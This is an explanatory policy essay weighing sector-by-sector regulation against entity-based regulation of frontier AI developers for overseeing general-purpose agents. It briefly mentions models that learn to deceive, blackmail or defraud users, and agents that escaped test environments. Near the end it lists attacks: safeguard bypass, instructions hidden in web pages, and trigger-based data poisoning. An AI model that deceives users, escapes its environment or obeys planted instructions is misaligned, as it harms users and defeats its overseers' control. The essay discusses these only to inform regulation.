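# Can sector-by-sector regulation oversee general-purpose AI agents?

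## Sector regulators and general-purpose agents

Sectoral regulation divides the oversight of business by industry or field, with a separate authority and statute for each. Banks answer to a banking supervisor, drug makers to a medicines agency, broadcasters to a communications regulator and lawyers, in most countries, to a bar or law society. This system assumes that each piece of work belongs to one field, or to a few known in advance. General-purpose AI agents strain that assumption. They are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, in many fields and with limited supervision.

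Suppose a man just home from the hospital gives a general-purpose agent access to his email and bank account and asks it to deal with the paperwork. The agent reads the discharge letter and puts a medication schedule in his calendar. It drafts an appeal against his insurer's refusal to pay for part of the stay, moves money out of a savings product to cover the bill in the meantime, and cancels a phone contract he no longer needs. Regulators of medicine, insurance, legal services, banking and telecommunications might each have authority over part of this work, but none has authority over all of it. If the appeal fails because the agent misread the discharge letter, an insurance regulator that investigates will find that the cause lies in medicine or software, where it has no authority.

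### The regulatory perimeter

A sector regulator has only the powers that a legislature gives it. Legislators usually name an activity, such as taking deposits or giving investment advice, forbid anyone to do it without permission, and set up an authority to grant permission and attach conditions. Under Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, for example, anyone who carries on a "regulated activity" without authorization or an exemption commits a criminal offense. Other statutes regulate types of product. In US federal law, whether an article counts as a drug depends largely on the use its maker intends for it. This test is harder to apply to software intended for nearly any use than to a pill.

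The regulatory perimeter is the limit of what an authority may supervise. Inside it, a financial regulator can write detailed rules, demand records, send examiners, vet senior managers, stop the sale of a product and fine firms. As a last resort, it can close a business by withdrawing its license. It can do much of this before anyone is harmed.

The same regulator has far fewer powers outside its perimeter. It can act against someone who performs a licensed activity without a license, warn the public, pass evidence to another authority, or ask the legislature to move the perimeter. It can also put indirect pressure on an outside company by telling licensed firms what to demand of their suppliers. It cannot ordinarily inspect a software company just because half the sector depends on its product. So a bank that uses an agent to answer customers is inside the perimeter, but the company that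 trained the agent's underlying model is usually outside it.

### What makes an agent different

No agreed test separates agents from other software. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list four traits that raise it:

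- the system pursues complex or longer-term goals;
- it copes with open-ended, unpredictable environments;
- it makes its own plan and adapts it as circumstances change;
- it acts directly, where a less agentic system only informs or advises a person.

A chess engine makes its own moves, but only within a game isolated from everything else. A chatbot that advises a hacker can handle a much wider range of situations, but it has no effect until the hacker acts on its advice. Toner and colleagues contrast the chatbot with a system that carries out the whole intrusion itself from one high-level instruction, which would score high on all four traits.

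Narrow software works in one field, so it is easy to tell which regulator is responsible for it. A chatbot covers many fields, but a person, often a licensed one, decides whether to act on its answers. A regulator cannot count on a general-purpose agent to stay within one field, or on a person to review its actions before they take effect.

The technical step from chatbot to agent is small. A developer takes a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and adds "scaffolding", which is software that feeds the model prompts and converts its output into commands, such as a click in a browser or a call to a payment service. The result of each command goes back to the model, which produces the next one, and the loop runs until the task is done or the agent gets stuck. Most agents also have some form of memory. The same model can therefore power both a harmless writing aid and an agent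 that moves money, and the fields an agent can work in depend heavily on the tools connected to it.

### The parties behind an agent

Four parties may have to answer for what an agent does. The model developer trains the underlying model. The builder of the agent product adds the scaffolding, chooses the tools and sets the default permissions. The deployer puts the product to use, such as an insurer using an agent to process claims. The user gives the instruction that starts the task.

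One company or person can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build models and sell agent products based on them. When the man in the example subscribes to one of those products himself, he is both deployer and user, and no licensed firm is on the agent's side of the transaction. His bank and insurer are regulated, but they are on the other side, receiving the agent's instructions.

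Suppose an agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account. The model may have misread a number, the builder may have let the agent pay without asking for confirmation, the deployer may have set no spending limit, or the instruction may have been vague. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators with overlapping remits coordinate, calls this the "many hands problem" in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). It adds that responsibility is even harder to establish when several agents work together and errors cascade from one to the next. The DRCF also holds that an agent's autonomy does not diminish an organization's responsibility to comply with the law. This is clear for a regulated deployer, but it leaves open how much of the burden should fall on a developer whose model the deployer often cannot inspect.

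### Current use and ability

AI use is growing fast, though the best recent figure is not specific to agents. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, which found that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. That figure includes people who only chat with a model as well as people who let it pay their bills, so near-daily use of agents must be lower. The poll also does not cover agents that firms run internally. The DRCF describes, for example, how the German insurer Allianz uses seven specialized agents to gather evidence and process a single claim for spoiled food.

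The DRCF sorts AI services into five levels of autonomy. A "tool" does only what someone asks in the moment. An "assistant" plans a few steps and proposes actions. An "operator" completes a bounded workflow once a person has authorized it. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work, with approval needed only for high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" manages resources with little human help. In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and called the top two levels largely theoretical. That placement may already be somewhat low, because the underlying models have improved quickly since then.

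The usual measure of that improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the agent's working time, and an agent often finishes such a task several times faster than the human. The 50% rate describes tasks of that length as a group, not each task. For example, GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

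By May 2026 the best models could complete tasks too long for the test to measure well, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, used much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the main figures, which he credits to the news site The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it has more than quadrupled since the DRCF's March paper. By contrast, when Toner and colleagues asked an agent in May 2024 to reserve a particular book at a particular Washington library branch, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

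A working week is the right order of magnitude for software tasks with a checkable answer, but probably a large overestimate for many other tasks. METR drew its original tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal notes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

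Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), a commentator's analysis of data that OpenAI and Google released about internal use, reports the widest gap. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the real-world time horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Naam criticizes those extrapolations more than METR's own measurements, and the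 data concern work inside AI companies, so the ratios are weak evidence about other uses, such as mortgage advice.

Low reliability does not make the regulator's job easier, because an agent that fails partway through a task may already have moved the user's savings and canceled their phone contract. Failures become more likely as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes a fifty-step task only about 60% of the time.

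### What a rule can attach to

Lawmakers who want to govern agents have to choose a trigger, the condition that brings someone under the rules. Activity-based regulation, usually called use-based in AI debates, applies to an activity regardless of who performs it. Model-based regulation depends on a property of an AI model, such as the computing power used to train it. Entity-based regulation depends on a characteristic of a firm, such as its size or spending, and covers the firm's activities as a whole. Lawmakers can also attach a rule to the agent, meaning the finished system with its tools and permissions. The examples in the table are invented.

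| Target | Trigger | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Use or activity | Someone performs a listed activity | Anyone who recommends a mortgage, in person or through software, must first check that the borrower can afford it |
| Model | A model has a listed property | Before releasing a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, the developer must test whether it helps people make weapons |
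| Agent | A system can act in a listed way | An agent that can spend money must identify itself as software and obtain a person's approval for any payment over $500 |
| Firm | A company passes a size or spending threshold | A company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI development must keep a risk plan for all its work, unreleased models included, and open its records to inspectors |

Sectoral regulation differs from activity-based regulation, though writers sometimes conflate them. A banking supervisor typically uses an activity, taking deposits, to decide who needs a license, and then supervises the whole firm, including its capital and management. In AI regulation, too, what triggers a rule can differ from what the rule governs. A rule triggered by a model's computing power may require the company behind the model to appoint a safety officer.

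### Why finance is the comparison

Finance has dealt with a version of this problem for decades, and few other industries have so long a record of separate regulators, firms that cross their boundaries, and an official power to extend supervision beyond those boundaries. In the United States, one federal commission oversees securities markets and another oversees futures, several agencies share oversight of banks, and the states supervise insurers. Large financial groups fall under several of these regulators because they own a bank, a broker and sometimes an insurer. Activity has also shifted from closely supervised firms to less supervised ones, a movement called migration. Since 2010 a council of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), has had the power to designate individual nonbanks (financial firms other than banks) for stricter supervision. The comparison with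 AI is imperfect, because a failing bank hurts others through unpaid debts and forced sales, whereas a flaw in a widely used model would do its damage through many copies making the same mistake.

### Three positions

Supporters of sector regulation want each existing authority to oversee agents within its own field, with more technical staff and closer coordination where needed. Supporters of entity-based regulation want regulators to supervise frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, as firms, whatever fields their products are used in. Others want rules for the models and agents themselves, with duties that apply regardless of who built the system or where it acts.

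## The case for relying on sector regulators

Supporters of sector regulation argue that the authorities that already know each field are the best judges of what software does there, and that a law aimed at AI as such would be less well informed. They can hold this view and still accept that agents may cause harm and that some authorities are not ready for them. British governments have taken this approach since 2023. Much of the case for it appears in the transcripts of two hearings that the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, held in February 2026. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) records evidence from three regulators: Ofcom, which covers communications and online safety, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial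 intelligence* (2026) records evidence from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

### Harm depends on the setting

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of the errors. If an agent wrongly flags one payment in fifty as suspicious, a bank that phones the customer to check may find that acceptable, but a welfare office that stops the payment before checking should not. Supporters conclude that whoever sets the standards for lending or benefits should also judge the agents that do this work. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that government regulates better when it can name a particular harm, and called the British system "primarily sector-led rather than sweeping across the economy horizontally".

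Facial recognition shows why the setting matters. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a Home Office report had found a false-match rate of up to 9.9% for Black women in the algorithm used with the police national database. Anyone who tests the algorithm can find that fault. But Stephenson added that police in London have used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger ethnic-minority populations. A perfectly accurate algorithm would not change that, because the police decide where to put the cameras, and an authority that certifies algorithms would have no say in that decision.

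Stephenson's other example supports the case for sector regulators less clearly. The tax authority, HMRC, used AI to look for people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country, and in 63% of the cases the person had not left permanently. Some had come home over the land border from Ireland, so the travel data missed their return. Someone who knew the border might have predicted this, but a laboratory test of the software probably would not have revealed it. Yet knowledge of a field prevents harm only if some authority has the job of applying it, and Stephenson named social security as one of the less well regulated areas, where extra rules or support might be needed.

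Firms make a similar argument about agents, according to the DRCF's April 2026 summary of talks with industry. They want regulators to set duties according to how much autonomy a system has and where it works, rather than label it "agentic" or "not agentic". They are right about the label, since any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, though they also have an obvious interest in lighter rules.

### Expertise and powers already in place

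A new authority would have to recruit engineers, learn each industry and wait for courts to settle what its powers mean. Existing regulators have already done some of this work. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that his organization employs around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Ofcom can also impose large fines under the Online Safety Act. The ICO is gaining powers to compel witnesses and to make a company pay for an outside technical report on how it built and tested a system.

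Some regulators have less of a head start than others. The EHRC's budget was £17.1 million in 2012, then considered the minimum for its legal duties, and has stayed there since. Stephenson described this as a 35% cut over ten years, and said that when an AI system discriminates, the commission is limited less by its powers than by its capacity to use them. Narayan pointed to a government fund for AI skills at regulators. A government that relies on existing regulators avoids the cost of a new one, but still has to pay for expertise at many of them.

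### Law that ignores the technology

Most legal duties concern what a person or firm does, whatever tools they use. An employer who unlawfully discriminates between job applicants is liable whether a manager or an agent drew up the shortlist. Narayan said that existing legal duties are the same whether a firm uses AI or another statistical method, such as linear regression. William Malcolm of the ICO made the same point about data protection law, which applies wherever someone processes personal data, whether to train a model or run a phone app.

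This has two advantages for overseeing agents. A firm cannot shed a duty by handing the work to software, and Parliament does not have to define an agent in a statute that might be out of date within a year. But enforcement usually comes after the harm. The EHRC backed an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the facial recognition software, which was worse at recognizing Black faces, did not recognize him. He could seek legal redress, but Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the driver could not have afforded to do so alone. Malcolm also conceded that neutral principles sometimes fit AI badly. For example, people can ask a company to delete their data, but the company cannot simply delete it from a trained model.

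### Room to experiment

Under use-based rules, a developer can build and release a model without permission, and duties begin when someone applies it to a regulated activity. Anyone who writes rules for development has to guess at future uses, and a wrong guess burdens harmless products as well as dangerous ones. In his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the machine learning researcher Jeremy Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every possible use, and that licensing development would concentrate power in a few companies. IBM told a US Senate hearing the same year that Congress should govern specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, has campaigned for the same approach.

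Sector regulators can also make experiments easier. For five years the ICO has run a "sandbox", a program in which companies develop products with the regulator's advice. In February 2026 the government was designing a larger one, the AI Growth Lab, which would relax some rules for tests across several sectors. Critics of use-based rules object that some dangers arise inside a developer's systems before anyone uses the product.

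In its 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the British approach. Their support is weak evidence that the approach works, because use-based rules put most of the duties on these companies' customers. Their support may also have faded, since the prime minister says in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript from November 30 (Byrne, 2026), that some people in the leading labs now think intervention is needed.

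### The cost of another authority

At least 13 British regulators already have remits that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly. Suppose a bank uses an agent to decide on loans. The financial regulator checks whether the bank treats customers fairly, the ICO checks how it uses their data, and the EHRC checks whether it discriminates. A new AI authority would have views on all of this, and the bank would have to reconcile them with those of the existing regulators. Some overlap exists even without a new authority. *DRCF*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst, describes a payment agent that commits fraud on a streaming platform and so concerns four regulators at once.

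Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, gave the best reply to this argument when she compared AI with medicines. She said that both can do enormous good and serious damage, and that no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. Breeze recalled early attempts to compare AI with fire or electricity, and said that governments typically leave general-purpose technologies to the regulators of the sectors they affect most. Breeze thought it was still undecided whether AI is such a technology or something closer to a drug. Narayan thought AI was much more like the internet.

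A medicines regulator approves a drug for stated conditions, based on trials in patients who have them, but a general-purpose model has no stated list of uses. Supporters could argue that an AI authority would have to approve the model for every use at once or examine each use separately, and that sector regulators are better placed to examine separate uses. This argument works for harms that depend on how the model is used. It is much weaker for an ability that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as helping to make a biological weapon, because an authority can test a model for that ability without knowing who the customers are.

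### The official positions

Britain's 2023 white paper gave existing regulators five principles to apply: safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. It did not put them into law. In a later reply to MPs, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, the government said its expert regulators were "best placed to apply rules to the use of AI". In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, the government had already promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models. No AI bill had followed more than two years later (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

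Pressure for an AI bill and a new regulator grew on September 14, 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the final report of its rights inquiry. The committee called the law "patchy and confused" and asked for both. According to Rijo, its proposals include duties for every company in the supply chain and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

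In a letter of September 23, Narayan (2026) said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but soon afterward he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports the second remark, along with Narayan's claim that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer told Breese that the claim was overstated, since a developer who copies without a license mainly risks a civil lawsuit. Ministers can make existing law look more protective than it is by counting every statute that might apply.

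The government's formal response of November 20 emphasized the continuing role of specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what Burnham wants other countries to agree to: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Burnham did not suggest that sector regulators could secure all of this. British policy still relies on them to oversee the uses of AI, but it relies on voluntary cooperation and a hoped-for international agreement for frontier developers.

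The Trump administration took a similar position on new agencies in its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It asked Congress not to create a federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely on existing agencies with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. It also asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. Gaps in federal oversight would then matter more, because fewer state rules would remain to cover them. The United States also has no federal data protection authority that covers the whole economy, as the ICO does.

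### Adding a coordinating body

The stronger version of this view keeps the sector regulators and adds a central body to share expertise, spot gaps and decide which regulator leads. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom would want such a body to delegate to Ofcom any matters within its expertise. Regulators would need to work together on products that span several fields, such as a companion chatbot that also acts as a therapist.

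Britain already has parts of this arrangement. The DRCF does joint research for its four members, and since October 2025 it has run roundtables and policy sessions with firms that build or use agents. The DRCF reports that these firms asked for common standards across every step of a customer's journey, so that they do not face a different rule at each one. The government's Regulatory Innovation Office helps regulators update rules and work together. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests leading models before release and discusses them with regulators such as Ofcom.

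None of these bodies can order a developer to change a model or delay its release. The DRCF is a voluntary forum whose members keep their own powers and can use them only within their remits. The institute is not a regulator either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to new models, or that a company will act when the institute's safety assessment differs from its own. An earlier government plan would have given the institute a basis in statute. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that he saw no reason to redesign the institute, because its access to unreleased models was already the best in the world.

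The regulators have little power to act before release, so pooling their powers through better coordination would not fill this gap. Officials from the ICO and the EHRC told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they cannot refuse approval for a new AI product. Companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but it has no veto. Narayan confirmed that most regulators check compliance after release.

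A well-designed coordinator could still name a lead regulator for each case, collect incident reports, lend engineers to small authorities and question a developer once on behalf of all the regulators. In the case of the insurance appeal that failed because an agent misread a discharge letter, it could pass the finding to the medical regulator and ask whether the same model misreads letters elsewhere. But if the developer declined to fix the fault, the coordinator would depend on one of its members having authority over the developer. Parliament could give the coordinator that authority, but this would create much of the AI regulator that supporters of sector regulation want to avoid. In finance, FSOC is a compromise of this kind, since it both coordinates regulators and designates firms.

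### What has to hold

For sector regulation to be enough, every serious harm must fall within some regulator's remit. Asked about gaps, Breeze could not immediately think of anything outside the remits of all three regulators, but he described "edge cases" on the border of Ofcom's powers. For example, the Online Safety Act covers services on which users interact with each other, search services and pornography sites, so a chatbot that offers none of these can escape it. Ministers noticed and asked Parliament for a power to close the gap. Supporters can fairly count this as the system correcting itself. But nobody seems to have looked for such gaps systematically. A Commons committee asked for an analysis in 2023, and Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in 2026 that he had not seen any review covering AI as a whole.

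Other harms have no obvious sector. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee refers to agents that broke out of test environments and gained access to government systems. An agent that escapes during a test is not lending money, giving medical advice or broadcasting, so no sector regulator has the job of checking the test beforehand, though laws against hacking might apply afterward.

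The regulator must also have power over someone who can prevent the harm. That is easiest when a licensed firm chooses the agent, limits its permissions and can switch it off. Supporters expect deployers who are held liable for failures to demand better models from developers, but deployers need bargaining power to do this. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to spot risks. Developers are also harder to influence from Britain because American and Chinese companies build most of the advanced models. Malcolm said that with agents it is often difficult to see where in the supply chain a decision is made, or even whether it is made in Britain.

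Finally, the activity has to stay where regulators can see it. If rules make a bank's agent slow or expensive, customers may give their passwords to a general-purpose agent and have it do the same work without a licensed firm acting for them. Ofcom, which oversees an estimated 150,000 online services, faces a similar problem. Breeze said the hardest to deal with are small, risky providers abroad that have little to lose in Britain. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers restrict access to them, but had not yet tested this power as of February 2026. Even that would not stop someone from running an agent on their own computer with a downloaded model.

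## The case for regulating frontier developers as firms

When a model misreads hospital discharge letters, the company that trained it can correct the fault for every customer at once, but no sector regulator usually has authority over that company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest argument for regulating such companies directly. It argues for rules that apply to a company because it is a large AI developer, regardless of the properties of any one model or how customers use it.

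Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Dean Ball, a policy writer, co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office. He was about to join OpenAI in mid-2026, so he now has a stake in such rules.

Their proposal aims only to prevent harm from the most advanced systems, and leaves aside narrow software such as a program that only processes insurance claims. Existing laws against fraud and other misuse would stay in force, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on uses and on models may be worth having too. They think regulation should, at least for now, mainly help the public and the government find out how large the risks are.

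### The case against rules on use

Some risks arise before anyone uses the product. A model that learns during training to deceive people carries that tendency into every later use. The bank or hospital that deploys it can rarely detect or fix the problem, and may itself be deceived. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that rules for users make little sense when the danger is an AI system that blackmails or defrauds its users. They concede that the evidence for deceptive models was preliminary and contested in 2025. But the argument also applies to more ordinary faults, since a hospital cannot retrain a model that misreads letters.

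Use-based rules also require legislators to say in advance which uses are risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that generalist lawmakers can foresee what a general-purpose model will do. Lawmakers may respond to this uncertainty by covering nearly every use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and larger business users write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any AI system whose decisions could have a "material impact" on a person's access to services such as banking, or to opportunities such as jobs. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that small steps toward a final decision might count. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. An employer who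 asked a chatbot to help draft the job description might have needed them too. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business to illustrate this, but they also say the bill exempted small businesses, so a mid-sized employer is a better example. A court might also have rejected such a broad reading.

They expect this kind of paperwork to discourage some firms from using AI and to lead others to leave decisions about it to senior management. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding to argue that general-purpose technologies produce benefits when many people experiment with them.

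This is a strong argument against laws that cover AI in every field and define the covered decisions loosely. It is weaker against sector regulators who apply existing duties, because those duties do not depend on a definition of AI. The argument about training is harder for supporters of sector regulation to answer. A financial regulator can order a bank to stop using a deceptive agent, but it usually cannot make the developer find out why the agent deceives people.

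### The case against compute triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan also oppose making a model's properties the trigger for regulation. Their example is California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers of these models would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Supporters chose 10²⁶ operations as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4, but nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that threshold.

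In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold. These models also do better when they use more inference compute, the computing power spent on answering each question. A training threshold doesn't count inference compute, so a model can become more capable without getting closer to it.

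Training compute used to be a better guide for regulators than it is now. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that large training runs needed so many chips and so much energy that regulators could track which companies were scaling up and roughly predict how capable their models would be.

It is also hard to say what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include:

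- the computing power that produced artificial training data;
- a run that failed and restarted from a saved copy;
- everything a model does after release, if it keeps learning from its work;
- the training of an earlier model that discovered the new model's design.

Each question has several defensible answers, so the same model might be covered in one state and not in the next. Developers would favor the answers that keep them below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes standard rules for such cases and warns that some earlier recommendations would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. Regulators have few ways to check. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that developers reported themselves.

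A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado cites Epoch AI projections that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 will by 2030. The first model passed that mark only in February 2025. Maldonado proposes that a government technical center write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

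Ball and Ramakrishnan had considered a trigger of that kind and thought it premature. Dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. And if finding one brought a company under the rules, the company would have a reason not to look for them.

LawAI, a legal research institute, defends compute thresholds as an effective way to limit a law's scope if lawmakers combine them with other tools and a capable body keeps the list of covered models current. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the governor requested after the veto, suggests using compute at most as an easy-to-apply first filter. That seems right, because errors matter less in a first filter than in a rule that alone decides which models the law covers.

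### Risks that no single model explains

Rules about how a company tests its models would miss some dangers, even if the tests measured each model's abilities perfectly. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that guards an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. In their second example, a developer fails to vet its staff, and an employee sabotages the systems that keep its work safe. In their third, a developer quietly abolishes the internal committee meant to prevent such failures.

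Other dangers come from combinations of models. Hundreds of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them reaches a compute threshold. A company may also have a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge.

A developer may also use a powerful model only internally, for example to trade on financial markets. A use-based rule could cover the trading, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, but many internal uses have no sector regulator. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentions recent incidents in which internally deployed models escaped their developers' test environments. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball expects that companies will increasingly make their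 most consequential decisions before any public release, including how far to let AI improve its own successors. Rules that apply only from release would come too late for those decisions.

These examples are the strongest part of the case, but they are better evidence for broad duties than for a particular trigger. A law could apply to any company that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a single model, and then regulate everything that company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this hybrid a sensible intermediate step but prefer a trigger based on the firm, partly because firms change more slowly than models.

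Two lists support the claim that frontier developers change more slowly than their models. Bommasani and colleagues named eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* named seven in 2026. No model appears on both lists, but six of the seven companies on the later list were also on the earlier one. The exception, the French company Mistral, was hardly new. A regulator that had spent the year getting to know the companies on the first list would still know most of those it needed to oversee.

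### Banks, drugs and systemic risk

American law regulates drugs mainly as products and banks mainly as firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how each business creates risk. Developing a drug takes years, the process changes little from year to year, and what the company does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. A bank sells a changing set of services, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think frontier developers are much more like banks, because their products change quickly and stay safe only through continuous monitoring.

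In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Ball described what such supervision might look like. A bank examiner can issue a "matter requiring attention", which tells a bank that a practice breaks no rule but could become a problem. The examiner returns months later to check what the bank has done about it. A supervisor of AI developers could do the same if, for example, a developer routinely gave new agents broad access to the company's own computers.

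The comparison works best for models that run on the developer's servers, where the company can change the model or its safeguards at any time. It works less well for downloadable models because the company cannot correct the copies people have already downloaded. A check before release therefore matters more for these models, as it does for a drug. Medicines agencies also inspect factories and track side effects after approval, so the contrast with drugs is less sharp than it sounds.

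Ball and Ramakrishnan also use the bank comparison to describe a danger that does not depend on catastrophic abilities, such as designing a weapon. They imagine an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker could trick it into ignoring its safeguards, hide instructions on web pages that its agents read, or plant training data that makes it malfunction when a certain signal appears. Any of these attacks could make systems across the economy fail unpredictably.

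If a developer also uses a flawed model internally, to build its next model or to watch for intruders, the flaw affects much more than the original product. A sector regulator would see only the failures in its own field, and might not realize that a hospital and a payment company had the same problem on the same morning.

### The billion-dollar trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample statutory wording that defines a "covered frontier developer" as any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human thinking across a wide range of tasks. Lawmakers could choose a different amount, count only spending on computing power, or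 combine several tests. Counting planned spending is useful because it can bring a company under the rules before it finishes a model.

Ball told 80,000 Hours that research spending is a good measure because large companies already track it for tax purposes. Because it is deductible, they are also more inclined to overstate it than to understate it. The measure works well for a company that does little besides AI. But Google also researches many other things, so someone would have to decide how much of its spending went into general-purpose models. The tax incentive applies to the total, so a company that wanted to avoid regulation could still understate the AI share.

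The trigger should cover few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Covering only those firms would spare startups and let a regulator with few experts concentrate on the companies that matter most. But any sufficiently high threshold has this advantage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same case for compute, arguing that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

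Dollar thresholds also go out of date. Toner and Fist, summarizing expert workshops in 2023, put the cost of training the most compute-intensive models at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Two years later, Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions. If costs keep rising, a billion-dollar threshold will eventually cover companies well behind the leaders unless lawmakers raise it. Still, they would probably have to revise it less often than a compute threshold, and a budget is easier for a legislator to understand than a training method.

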